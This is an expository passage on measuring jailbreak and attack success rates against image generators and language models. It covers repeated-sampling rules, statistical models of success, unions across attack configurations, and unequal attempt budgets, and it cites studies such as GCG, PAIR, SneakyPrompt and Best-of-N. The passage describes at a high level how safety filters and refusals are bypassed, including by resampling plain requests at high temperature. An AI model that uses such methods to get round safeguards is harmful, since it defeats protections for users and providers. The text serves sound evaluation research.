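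Generating new images from prompts that have already succeeded is a good way to separate reliable prompts from lucky ones, because luck in the first three images does not carry over to the new ones. But this gives no information about prompts that failed all three times, some of which would have succeeded with a fourth or fifth image.

The same distinction explains how the defence SAeUron could lower one success rate and raise another. In Xue and colleagues' test on FLUX.1 Dev, slightly more prompts succeeded at least once with the defence than without it, but the successful prompts gave an average of 3.7 unsafe images out of ten instead of 4.6.

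### Raising the any-of-n rate without raising the average

Changing the generator's settings can also change how success is spread over prompts without changing the average success rate. The best evidence comes from language models, whose temperature setting controls how randomly they choose each word. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer almost every time, so each prompt succeeds almost always or almost never. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers.

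Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an earlier study that reported much higher attack success when it varied such settings. They used the same 100 harmful prompts and 49 settings on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. They drew 49 answers for each prompt and setting, which let them estimate each prompt's chance of success as well as the rate for the whole set.

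The single-sample rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate climbed with temperature because many prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success. Many prompts that had often worked also became less reliable, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

Gains and losses in individual prompts' chances of success don't cancel out under any-of-49, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 49 attempts succeeds. A prompt whose chance per attempt falls from 100% to 80% still counts almost every time. A prompt whose chance rises from zero to 2% counts 63% of the time, and one that rises to 5% counts 92% of the time.

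If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, the single-sample rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. If the first 20 instead succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time, the single-sample rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is 93.5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the attack's success rate increased because settings that give varied answers were combined with a rule that needs only one success, not because of the settings alone. This partly contradicts the earlier study, which presented certain settings as making models more vulnerable. Their conclusion holds less well for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose single-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature.

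Defences can also change how success is spread over prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested language models on 100 goals with 100 attempts at each. On Gemma-2-9B, they compared the defences SAGE, which makes the model judge each request before answering, and LlamaGuard, a separate classifier that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard 95.6%, so by the single-sample rate the attack succeeded about 20 times as often against LlamaGuard. Under any-of-100, however, the attack succeeded on 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against LlamaGuard.

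These percentages correspond to about 20 successful attempts against SAGE, spread over 12 goals, and about 440 against LlamaGuard, spread over 10. The attack sent the same text for every attempt at a given goal. LlamaGuard always classifies the same text the same way, so it acts like a prompt filter and blocks either all or none of a goal's attempts. SAGE's decision is part of the model's answer, which varies randomly, so each attempt has a separate, very small chance of getting through.

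An any-of-n rate is also meaningless if the attempts are copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes this error in its own early experiments, which fixed both the attack text and the model's randomness, so the 100 answers per goal were in effect one answer repeated. The researchers found the problem by counting the distinct answers, then reran all the tests at a temperature of 1. Generating all n images from the same seed would cause the same problem.

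### Growth over hundreds or thousands of samples

Published tests of image generators usually produce only three to 25 images per prompt. Research on language models has used up to 10,000 attempts per goal, and has led to a dispute about how fast the share of goals not yet reached shrinks as the number of attempts, N, increases.

If every goal had the same chance p per attempt, the share of goals still not reached after N attempts would be (1 − p)ᴺ. This share would halve with every fixed number of extra attempts and soon be close to zero. In real tests, the number of goals reached grows much more slowly. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, an attack that succeeded in 4.28% of individual attempts on an undefended Gemma-2-9B reached 62 of 100 goals within 100 attempts per goal, whereas equal chances would have given almost 99.

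Testers can draw such a curve from one set of stored outputs, without repeating the experiment for every N. If they have stored M outputs for a goal and k of them are unsafe, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one unsafe output is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N). For example, if three of ten stored images are unsafe, a random four of them include at least one unsafe image with probability 1 − 35/210, or 83.3%. Averaging this chance over all goals for each N gives the curve up to N = M.

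#### The power law and the Beta model

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that the success of repeated attempts follows a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) examines a form of this law in which the share of goals not yet reached after N attempts is proportional to N⁻ᵇ, for some constant b. Each doubling of N then removes the same fraction of the remaining goals. A tester could fit b to a small experiment and use it to predict the results of a much larger one.

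*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success, which varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution. This model gives a reason for the power law. After many attempts, the prompts with a high chance have all succeeded, and those that remain have chances close to zero. The remaining share then shrinks at a rate that depends only on how many prompts have chances near zero, which the Beta parameter α determines. For large N, the remaining share is proportional to N raised to the power −α.

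The Beta distribution fitted to the MMA-Diffusion figures has an α of 0.41, so generating ten times as many images would still leave about 39% of the previously unreached prompts without a success. The any-of-n rate would be 62% for ten images and 85% for 100. If every prompt had the same 24% chance of success per image, the rate would be 94% for ten images and practically 100% for 100. The Beta figures illustrate the slow growth but are not forecasts, since they extend a curve fitted to results for one and four images.

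#### Two objections to the Beta model

*Depth, Not Breadth* reports in its supplement that a single Beta distribution does not fit its data, because the distribution of success chances across goals has two peaks. A Beta distribution can have two peaks only at 0 and 1, so it can't describe a set of prompts with one group near zero and another around, say, 40%.

Biroli disputes the power law itself. He ran repeated attacks on five language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful prompts. Under a power law, the exponent b would be the same at every number of attempts N, but in his data it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. He proposes that the logarithm of a prompt's chance of success on each attempt roughly follows a normal distribution. Fewer prompts then have a chance very close to zero than under a Beta distribution,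 so the number that have not yet succeeded falls faster as attempts increase.

Biroli fitted both statistical models to 100 attempts per prompt and used them to predict the results for up to 10,000. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his model's predictions of the unreached share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by about 1.7 and 1.9. His model also did better when he switched to a stricter judge of what counted as harmful. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on these language models, but most of the experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user of an online service can't do.

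Other researchers had reported a third finding, that at very large N the power law gives way to exponential growth, which would mean that attacks suddenly become more effective. Biroli argues that this change comes from the limited number of prompts in the test. Once all the easier prompts have succeeded, the unreached share depends on the single hardest prompt. If that prompt has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of remaining unreached after N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. When Biroli used smaller subsets of his prompts, the change came at a smaller N, as his explanation predicts.

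The choice between the two curves matters little for tests with a few images per prompt. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A prompt filter makes a bigger difference, because both curves eventually reach 100%. A realistic curve for a system with a filter needs a separate group of prompts whose chance of success is zero.

#### More images or more attack prompts

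Biroli's experiments also distinguish between two ways to use a fixed number of attempts. A tester can draw more outputs from the same attack prompt, or write more attack prompts for the same goal and draw one output from each. The chance of success varies between attack prompts for one goal, just as it varies between goals. Ten outputs from one attack prompt can all fail because that prompt is poor, but ten different prompts are unlikely to be equally poor.

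In Biroli's model, generating more outputs from each attack prompt is about as effective as trying more prompts, as long as the number of outputs per prompt is small. Beyond a certain number, further outputs from the same prompt add less and less. From his fitted values, that number is about 15 for Gemma-2-9B but less than two for Llama-3.1-8B. On a model like Llama-3.1-8B, even two outputs from one attack prompt are less effective than one output from each of two prompts.

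## Counting a goal as reached when any of several runs succeeds

The increase in success rate from the any-of-m rule depends on m, the rule for success within each run, and what changes between runs. Papers use "run", "trial" and "configuration" for different kinds of repeat.

### What changes from one run to the next

The simplest way to repeat an attack is to keep its prompt and generate new images from it. Some papers call this a new run, though strictly it isn't one, because the attack procedure doesn't start again. If every image uses a new seed, the draws for a given prompt are independent.

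A tester can also restart the whole procedure with a new random seed, which usually produces a different attack prompt. Restarts are independent for a given goal as long as nothing carries over from one to the next. An attack like ICER, by Chin and colleagues, stores successful prompts and uses them as examples for later goals, so each run has to begin with the original store. Even then, outcomes within a run are linked, because one early success can help with many later goals. Three runs on their 466 nudity prompts therefore give three independent measurements of the overall rate, not 1,398 independent outcomes.

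The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds can differ greatly depending on whether each attempt restarts the attack or only draws a new image from the same prompt. Suppose each run of an attack has a 50% chance of finding a prompt that succeeds in 80% of tests, and otherwise finds a useless one. A run whose prompt is tested once then has a 40% chance of success, so five restarts reach the goal with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%. Running the attack once and testing its prompt five times reaches the goal only about 50% of the time, because half of all runs find a useless prompt.

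Runs with different settings, such as the template or the number of rounds, can't be assumed to have the same chance of success. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their individual chances of failure. This formula doesn't apply when one run continues another. For example, a one-round search may be the first round of a three-round search, in which case their outcomes are not independent.

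Pooling variants of a method, such as versions that write attack prompts of different lengths, raises the same problems. Variants often start from the same text, and a tester may add one after seeing where the others failed. Because formulas that assume independence are unreliable here, the tester has to check the results for each goal and count the goals that at least one variant reached.

Chouldechova and colleagues write separate formulas for success in any of K redraws, under any of a set of prompt transformations, and under any of a set of system settings. They point out that if every transformation leaves the prompt unchanged, the formula for transformations becomes the one for redraws. Part of the gain from trying many variants may therefore come from the extra draws alone. A fair control would repeat one variant as many times as there are variants.

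Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that repeats are not copies of one another by counting the distinct answers for each goal and dividing the median count by the number of draws. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main repeated tests. A low ratio suggests that repeats were copied, but a filter that blocks every attempt also produces one, because it returns the same refusal each time.

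### Combining an image rule with a run rule

Let Q be the chance that a run succeeds under its k-of-n image rule, which the binomial formula given earlier supplies. If m runs are independent and have the same Q, they all fail with probability (1 − Q)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − (1 − Q)ᵐ.**

For restarts that find different attack prompts, Q is the average chance over the prompts that the procedure might find for that goal.

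Suppose each image has a 10% chance of being unsafe and each run produces four images:

| Rule within a run | One run | Any of 2 runs | Any of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 4 images | 34.4% | 57.0% | 87.8% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 10.2% | 23.6% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.37% | 0.74% | 1.8% |
| All 4 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The 2-of-4 rule is meant to be strict, and in one run it cuts the 10% single-image rate to about 5%. Two runs bring the rate back to 10%, and five raise it to about 24%. With eight runs it reaches 34.9%, which is higher than the any-of-4 rule gives in one run. A paper that states its image rule but not its run rule can therefore make its reported success rate look far more conservative than it is.

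Grouping also matters when k is above 1. Five runs of four images make 20 images, and the chance that at least two of those 20 are unsafe is 60.8%. The nested rule gives only 23.6% because two unsafe images must fall in the same run. Under an any-of-4 rule, grouping makes no difference because one unsafe image in any run is enough.

A tester can also combine a lax image rule with a strict run rule. If a run succeeds when any of its four images does, but at least three of the five runs must succeed, the rate is 22.6%. This is almost the same as the rate when a run needs at least two successful images but only one of the five runs must succeed. These figures are for a single goal. Across a test set, the share of goals reached in at least one run grows more slowly as runs are added, because the goals differ in their chance of success.

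### The mean, the best run and the union

There are three common ways to summarize several runs. The mean is the average of the runs' success rates, the best is the highest of those rates, and the union is the share of goals that at least one run reached.

The mean success rate across runs is at most the best run's rate, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The best run's rate is at most the union rate, which counts a goal as reached if any run reached it, because the union includes every goal the best run reached. The mean equals the best only if all runs have the same rate, and the best equals the union only if the best run reached every goal that any other run reached. With m runs, the union rate is at most m times the mean, because each run can add no more goals than it reached.

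In the earlier example with 32 images, the mean and the best were both 50% under the any-of-4 rule, but the union was 75%. More runs can therefore raise the union even when every run has the same success rate.

When the runs are random restarts, the best run's success rate mostly reflects luck. If five runs each attempt the same 100 goals, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the mean success rate will be about 50% and the best run's about 56%, while about 97% of goals will be reached by at least one run. On new goals, the best run's seed would still be expected to succeed about 50% of the time.

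The best of several settings is more useful, because a tester can use that setting again. But a tester who chooses the setting on the same goals used to measure its success rate will still overestimate that rate somewhat. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the best attack chosen on the test goals from one chosen on separate data.

### The case for reporting all three

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report all three summaries for any attack with adjustable settings, along with the success rate for every setting tested. They call the union "Union Coverage" and add a Variant Sensitivity Measure, (best − mean) / best. The measure is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one works.

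Their first case study uses PAIR, an automated attack on language models that revises its prompt over several rounds. They tested three templates, each with one, two and three rounds, on 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the best of these nine configurations had a success rate of 69%, while the mean over all nine was 39.7%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 51.6%. The sensitivity measure was 0.425 for Mistral-7B and 0.312 for Qwen3-0.6B.

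The table gives their results for the three templates at each number of rounds. The last row, calculated from their published rates, shows the union expected if each template's successes fell on the 100 requests at random, independently of the other templates.

| | Mistral, 1 round | Mistral, 2 | Mistral, 3 | Qwen, 1 round | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the templates | 20.0% | 40.0% | 59.0% | 31.3% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
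| Best template | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| Union of the templates | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |
| Union expected at random | 48.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% | 67.7% | 91.9% | 96.5% |

The union exceeds the best template by 18 to 31 percentage points, so the best template's figure alone leaves out many requests that PAIR can get answered. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates succeed on different requests.

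That is true of these results, but it doesn't show that the templates specialise. Every union in the table is slightly below the one expected at random. Three runs of the same template with new seeds might have produced much the same gain, but Maple and colleagues did not run that control. They used a single stream of attempts per configuration to keep repeated sampling out of the comparison, but combining three templates still gives each goal three tries.

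The nine configurations may not be nine separate runs either. The union over all nine is 88% on Mistral and 93% on Qwen, the same as the union over the three templates with three rounds. The six shorter searches therefore reached no additional goals, which would be surprising if they were fresh attempts but expected if they were early stages of the same three searches. In that case, the nine-configuration mean averages finished searches with unfinished ones. With only the three-round results, the sensitivity measure falls from 0.425 to 0.145 on Mistral and from 0.312 to 0.111 on Qwen.

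#### Thirty-six settings of another attack

The second case study uses bijection learning, an attack that sends requests in a letter code. Maple and colleagues tested 36 configurations, combining six values of each of two settings, and generated one answer per request in each configuration.

| Model | Mean | Best | Union | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.94% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
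| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.08% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.69% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

The Llama result is the most striking. No single configuration got more than 17 of the 100 requests answered, but together they got 43.

The mean is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the testers chose to try. On Qwen, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out would triple the mean to 21.25% and lower the sensitivity measure to 0.59, but would not change the best figure or the union. A long list of useless settings therefore makes an attack's best figure look unrepresentative. A longer list can also inflate the union, because adding settings can raise it but never lower it.

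The best configuration on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the code was effectively switched off. On Mistral, that row of the grid accounted for 95 of the 100 requests. Much of the "attack surface" in this case study therefore comes from requests that the attack barely disguised, and a reader might reasonably not count these as successes of bijection learning.

Maple and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that papers should report the best figure because it shows what an attacker can achieve. They agree that this figure correctly summarizes the strongest configuration, but point out that an attacker can try more than one. The second is that readers can already work out the spread from existing papers' tests of different settings. Those tests usually give a rate per setting without listing which requests each setting got answered, and the union depends on how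 much those sets of requests overlap. From the three Mistral rates at three rounds (53%, 55% and 69%), a reader could infer only that the union was between 69% and 100%.

Their evidence covers two attacks, 100 requests and three small open models, so it doesn't establish how large the gaps are elsewhere. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that accept both images and text, found something similar when counting a goal as reached if any of eleven different attacks succeeded. With a guard model screening the requests, the best single attack reached only 53–73% of the goals that the eleven reached together. The paper also reports how often each attack was the only one to reach a goal, which shows whether the combined result depends on one attack or on many.

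### Two counting rules in one table

Chin and colleagues compare ICER with seven other attacks on six protected image generators. For two of the seven, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, they combine versions that write attack prompts of different lengths and count a goal as reached if any version succeeds. In the same table, they report the mean of three full runs for ICER.

These counting rules favour the two older attacks over ICER. If P4D succeeds on a goal with any of its prompt lengths, the goal counts in full, but a goal that ICER reaches in one of three runs counts as a third of a success. ICER still had the higher nudity rate on a generator protected by the erasure method ESD, at 48.71% to P4D's 33.05%. Counting a goal in full when any ICER run reached it would have widened that gap or left it unchanged.

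The published figures are not enough to determine how much wider it would have been. For nudity, the standard deviation over ICER's three runs was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points on the six generators. So the overall rate was stable, but the runs could have reached nearly the same goals or quite different ones.

The mixed rules also have little effect on which attack came second. In nine of the table's twelve comparisons (six generators, with nudity and violence tested separately), the strongest rival was an attack whose results Chin and colleagues did not pool. Ring-A-Bell's percentages are also based on different prompts from ICER's. Chin and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on its own published prompts, 95 for nudity and 250 for violence, instead of the 466 and 216 that they used for ICER.

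The bias can also favor a paper's own attacks. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that read both images and text. It ran every attack with a random component five times and counted a goal as reached if any run succeeded. It ran the other attacks once. All five of the paper's own attacks had a random component. On GPT-5.4-nano, the best of these had a success rate of 78.67%, compared with 25.73% for the strongest single-run rival.

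The five-run rule alone probably didn't produce a lead of that size. An older attack that also had five runs reached only 4.27%, and Reza and colleagues report that the overall pattern is similar when they use the mean, though the figures that show this are only in the appendix. The rule could have produced such a lead, because an attack that reaches 78.67% of goals in at least one of five runs could have a mean success rate as low as 15.7% per run.

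Chin and colleagues also compare three ways of choosing ICER's stored examples, using the mean of three runs for two of them and apparently a single run for the third. This mixture does not bias the comparison, because a single run estimates the same quantity as the mean of three, only less precisely.

### Stopping at the first success

Many attacks try one prompt after another and stop when one works. Stopping early doesn't change an any-success count, because later failures can't cancel a success. But it makes the stored images unsuitable for estimating the single-sample rate.

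Suppose a search stops at the first unsafe image or after ten tries, and that one goal succeeds on every try while another never does. The first goal contributes one image and the second ten, so one image in 11, or 9%, is unsafe. The single-sample rate averaged over the two goals is 50%. The share of unsafe images understates how easily the attack works because easy goals need few tries and so contribute few images.

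The reported rate also depends on when the search stops. Chin and colleagues removed each goal from ICER's list once it was reached and stopped the nudity search after 2,000 iterations. When they instead continued until 300 iterations in a row had passed without a new success, ICER's rate against ESD was 60.94%, compared with 48.71% in the main table. Against AdvUnlearn, the most resistant of the six generators, the longer search reached 27.25% instead of 17.60%.

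#### Testing the final prompt again

The success rate during a search can be far higher than the rate when the tester generates new images from the prompts the search found. For example, a search that tries 20 prompts for each goal without using earlier results, where each prompt has a 10% chance of success, will reach 87.8% of its goals. Each prompt it finds will still have only a 10% chance of working the next time.

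In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) measured success during the search for a prompt, which they call the "one-time" rate, and success when the same prompts are used again later, which they call the "re-use" rate. (This is a different team from the one behind *MMA-Diffusion*.) The search stops when an image has passed the safety filter and matches the intended content closely enough, or after a maximum number of tries, in which case it returns the best prompt found so far.

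The paper defines these rates as successes divided by the total number of queries, but they must have been calculated by counting one outcome per goal. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, the one-time rate was 100% even though the search needed 9.51 queries on average, which would be impossible if every query counted.

The last column below multiplies the two published rates to estimate the share of all goals for which the search found a prompt that also worked when reused. This assumes that only successful prompts were tested again.

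| Safety filter | One-time | Re-use | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 100% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 71.52% | 71.52% |
| Image classifier based on CLIP | 100% | 69.71% | 69.71% |
| Classifier for dogs and cats | 99.43% | 59.25% | 58.91% |
| List of forbidden words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 78.84% | 100% | 78.84% |
| DALL·E 2's filter (type unknown) | 57.15% | 100% | 57.15% |

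When the prompts were re-used, the filters that examine the image let through only 59–72% of them, because the images were new. The two text filters give the same result again because the words are unchanged. DALL·E 2's results resembled those of a text filter in this test, although that is weak evidence about how OpenAI had built it.

The re-use rate can be higher than the one-time rate because the two have different denominators. The 78.84% one-time rate is a share of all goals, while the 100% re-use rate is a share of the prompts that had already succeeded. The text classifier stopped the attack on about a fifth of the goals, so those goals had no successful prompt to test again. A higher re-use rate therefore does not show that prompts work better when re-used. *OrchJail* (2026), which tests image generators that use software tools, has the same pattern, with a one-time rate of 66.27%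 and a re-use rate of 79.11% for its own attack on one system.

Retesting can reveal differences between attacks that look equal during the search. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, SneakyPrompt and an older text attack called TextBugger both had a one-time rate of 100%, but their re-use rates were 69.35% and 38.65%. Retesting can also reveal the effect of changing the search settings. When Yang and colleagues required a closer match to the intended content, SneakyPrompt's one-time rate stayed the same but its re-use rate fell.

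Later work found a similar difference between image and text filters. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), the success rate against a filter that uses both text and image fell from 100% to about 50% on re-use, while the rate against a word list stayed at 100%. The drop is smaller in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), where SneakyPrompt's rate fell from 12.3% to 9.7% on one system and from 10.0% to 9.3% on another.

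Some newer services use a language model to filter text, and it can judge the same text differently from one run to the next. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) therefore tried each successful prompt ten times and reported how often it passed the filter. The average pass rate was above 80% for most versions of the attack, and every prompt in the reported distribution passed at least six times out of ten. Counting a prompt as reusable if any of the ten attempts passed would have given a reuse rate of 100% and hidden this variation.

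## Comparisons in which the two sides had different numbers of attempts

If one attack had more attempts than another under an any-success rule, the extra attempts may explain part or all of its higher success rate. The best-documented examples come from language models, where an attempt is one response to a request.

### 392 responses against one

Huang and colleagues ran the original study that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated with extra temperature settings. It introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's output settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds computed text to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

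Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each figure came about. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses per request at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG refined its added text over 500 steps, then generated only one response, using the final text at one fixed setting.

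The 89% is only approximately an any-of-392 rate because the scoring model can pick the wrong response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection step gave a modestly lower rate than having the judge assess every response.

With 392 attempts, even a very weak attack looks strong. A request with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. If every request had the same chance, 0.56% per response would be enough for a success rate of 89%. The published figures alone therefore can't rule out that a single GCG response was 55 times as likely to succeed as a single response from the attack with 392 attempts.

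The real difference per response was surely much smaller, because requests vary in difficulty. In the repeat experiment, single responses to unchanged requests had a success rate of about 20%, compared with 31% for GCG, so GCG might well have had the higher rate if each method had been given one response. This comparison is rough because it uses two separate experiments, but it suggests the opposite of the published result.

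Chouldechova and colleagues propose a fairer test that gives GCG as many attempts as the other attack. GCG's 500 steps produce 500 versions of the added text, some of them possibly identical. A tester could take 392 of these, draw one response from each, and count the attack as successful on a request if any response succeeds. They did not report running this test, so it is unclear which attack would succeed on more requests.

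GCG would probably gain a good deal from more attempts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares attacks at equal computation and finds that existing attacks do better when they draw multiple responses than when they use only one, made of the model's most likely words. The paper also reports that further optimisation sometimes makes an attack prompt worse, so the last of GCG's 500 versions may not have been its best.

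### Redrawing the plain request

An attack can also get more attempts than the baseline it is compared with. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight language models with 160 requests. Each attack had about 50 attempts per request and counted as successful if any attempt worked. For the baseline, they sent each request unchanged and only once. The difference in success rate between an attack and this baseline therefore includes the effect of about 49 extra attempts as well as the effect of the attack itself.

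Chouldechova and colleagues ran the missing baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. They sent each unchanged request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one response per request. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others were below 60% on Llama 2. Repeating the unchanged request thus seems to have worked about as well as the best attack and better than most.

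Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but did not check this.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, such a high temperature favours any-of-50 rates, though the published attacks might also have done better at that temperature. Second, many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, arguably break it for seven, and clearly not break it for two. Models readily answer mild requests, which helps the baseline. With more clearly harmful requests, redrawing would probably succeed less often, leaving more room for an attack to make a difference.

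*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone who introduces an attack and scores it by its best of K responses should show that it beats the best of K responses to the unchanged request. It also recommends reporting two baselines. If an attack gets five responses, the tester should send the unchanged request once and also five times. The difference between the two baselines shows the effect of repetition, and the difference between the five-response baseline and the attack shows the effect of changing the request.

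Suppose an attack on an image generator tries up to 20 versions of a prompt, makes one image from each and reaches 60% of its goals. Suppose also that, for every goal, each image made from the unchanged prompt has a 5% chance of success. Making 20 images per goal from the unchanged prompt would reach 64.2% of the goals, so the attack does slightly worse than repeating that prompt. Comparing the attack with only one image per goal from the unchanged prompt would make it look 12 times as successful as no attack.

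Redrawing can be effective on real image generators even without an attack. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models from which a concept such as nudity had been erased. They took prompts that gave a safe image with the benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the starting noise. With the least robust erasure method, the erased content came back in 55% of the new images.

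For those prompts, an average of 55% per image implies an any-of-4 rate of between 55% and 95.9%, depending on how evenly success is spread over the prompts. If a paper reported an ASR-4 of 80% for an attack on the same prompts, the attack might have helped a lot or not at all, and a reader could not tell which from a baseline of one plain image per prompt.

### A ranking that reversed

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small language models with 50 harmful requests. In a follow-up on Vicuna-7B, they changed the number of attempts for two of the attacks: DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, and an attack they call rewriting, which revises the request over several rounds. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the responses against written criteria.

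| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | One response | Five searches of up to five rounds each, so up to 25 responses |
| Success rate | 32% | 64% |
| Changed set-up | Five responses | One search of up to five rounds, so up to five responses |
| Success rate | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points in the original set-up and trailed by 50 in the changed one.

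The extra responses are enough to explain DeepInception's gain. If 32% of individual responses succeed, the share of requests with at least one success in five responses would be between 32% and 85.5%, depending on how the successes are spread over the requests. The observed 66% is within that range.

Rewriting's loss is harder to attribute because the attack had both fewer responses and only one starting point instead of five. A search that starts badly may never recover, since each revision builds on the one before. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the response limit.

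A quick calculation suggests that the starting points mattered a great deal. If one search has a 16% chance of success on every request, at least one of five independent searches succeeds 58.2% of the time, which is close to the 64% in the original set-up. A test with five searches of one round each would have helped to separate the two explanations, because it would have kept both the five starting points and the limit of five responses.

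The two attacks may have had different numbers of attempts even in the follow-up's changed set-up. In the original set-up, rewriting produced up to 25 responses, but the judge chose only among the final revisions of the five searches, so at most five responses could count as a success. The follow-up allowed both attacks "at most five candidate responses per goal", but its description doesn't specify whether the judge again considered only final revisions. If the judge did, rewriting had one response that could count and DeepInception had five.

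Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for the reversal and did not repeat the complete experiment. They conclude only that the ranking of the two attacks is unstable when the set-up changes. Their figures support this conclusion but don't show that DeepInception is the better attack.

### What an equal attempt budget equalises

Giving both sides the same number of attempts removes the advantage that one side had in the 392-to-1 comparison purely from having more chances to succeed. Which side ranks higher can still depend on how many attempts each gets.

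In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attacks on language models under the same limit on target calls, meaning responses from the model under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five calls per request, the TAP attack had a success rate of 60.5% and Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, had 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Because the ranking can depend on the budget, the paper plots the success rate at every budget from one call to 100. The ranking of image attacks can likewise change between ASR-1 and ASR-4.

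They count every response from the target model, including refusals, blocked responses and any that an attack uses for practice before it starts. Otherwise an attack could do much of its searching without being counted.

The results also support using simple baselines. The target models ran at temperature zero, which rules out resampling the same prompt as a baseline. Best-of-N is the nearest equivalent, and its success rate averaged 81.3% over five models with up to 100 calls. It beat six of the seven attacks that use a language model or automated search to improve their prompts.

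A comparison with unequal numbers of attempts can still be informative if the attack with fewer attempts has the higher success rate. CodeAttack has only eight fixed templates, so it used at most eight calls per request, but its success rate averaged 90.7%. PAIR had up to 100 calls and averaged 60.8%, so CodeAttack's lead can't be due to extra attempts. When the attack with more attempts leads, as in the Generation Exploitation comparison, the result is ambiguous because the extra attempts may account for the lead.

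#### Computation and helper models

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can still differ greatly in how much other work they do. Many use a separate language model to write or revise their prompts. In another test, He and colleagues allowed 20 target calls per request and also counted the calls to this helper model. The table gives averages over five target models. ReCode is He and colleagues' own attack.

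| Attack | Success rate | Helper-model calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 43.4% | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 18.0% | 0 |
| TAP | 39.2% | 49.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 57.0% | 18.7 |
| ReCode | 81.0% | 7.0 |

TAP made about 50 helper calls for at most 20 target calls. GCG is more extreme. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, it used 512 candidate texts at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in total, before it produced the one response that counted. Measured in responses, this is the same budget as sending a fixed template once.

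One solution is to count computation instead of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes adding up the arithmetic operations in every part of an attack, including optimisation steps, helper models, the target and the judge. It estimates that running a language model once takes 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens (pieces of text). A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 1,000 tokens would need about 14 trillion operations.

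He and colleagues object that outsiders can't calculate an attack's total computation for closed models, because providers don't disclose how much each response takes. They also argue that running a helper model and querying the target aren't interchangeable. An attacker can run a helper model privately for as long as they like, but every request to a commercial service risks a warning or a ban. Target calls are therefore the better measure for attacks on online services. For open models that run on the attacker's own computer, no provider monitors the calls, so computation seems the more relevant limit. He and colleagues acknowledge that target calls also leave out the length of the responses, the price and the human work of writing templates.

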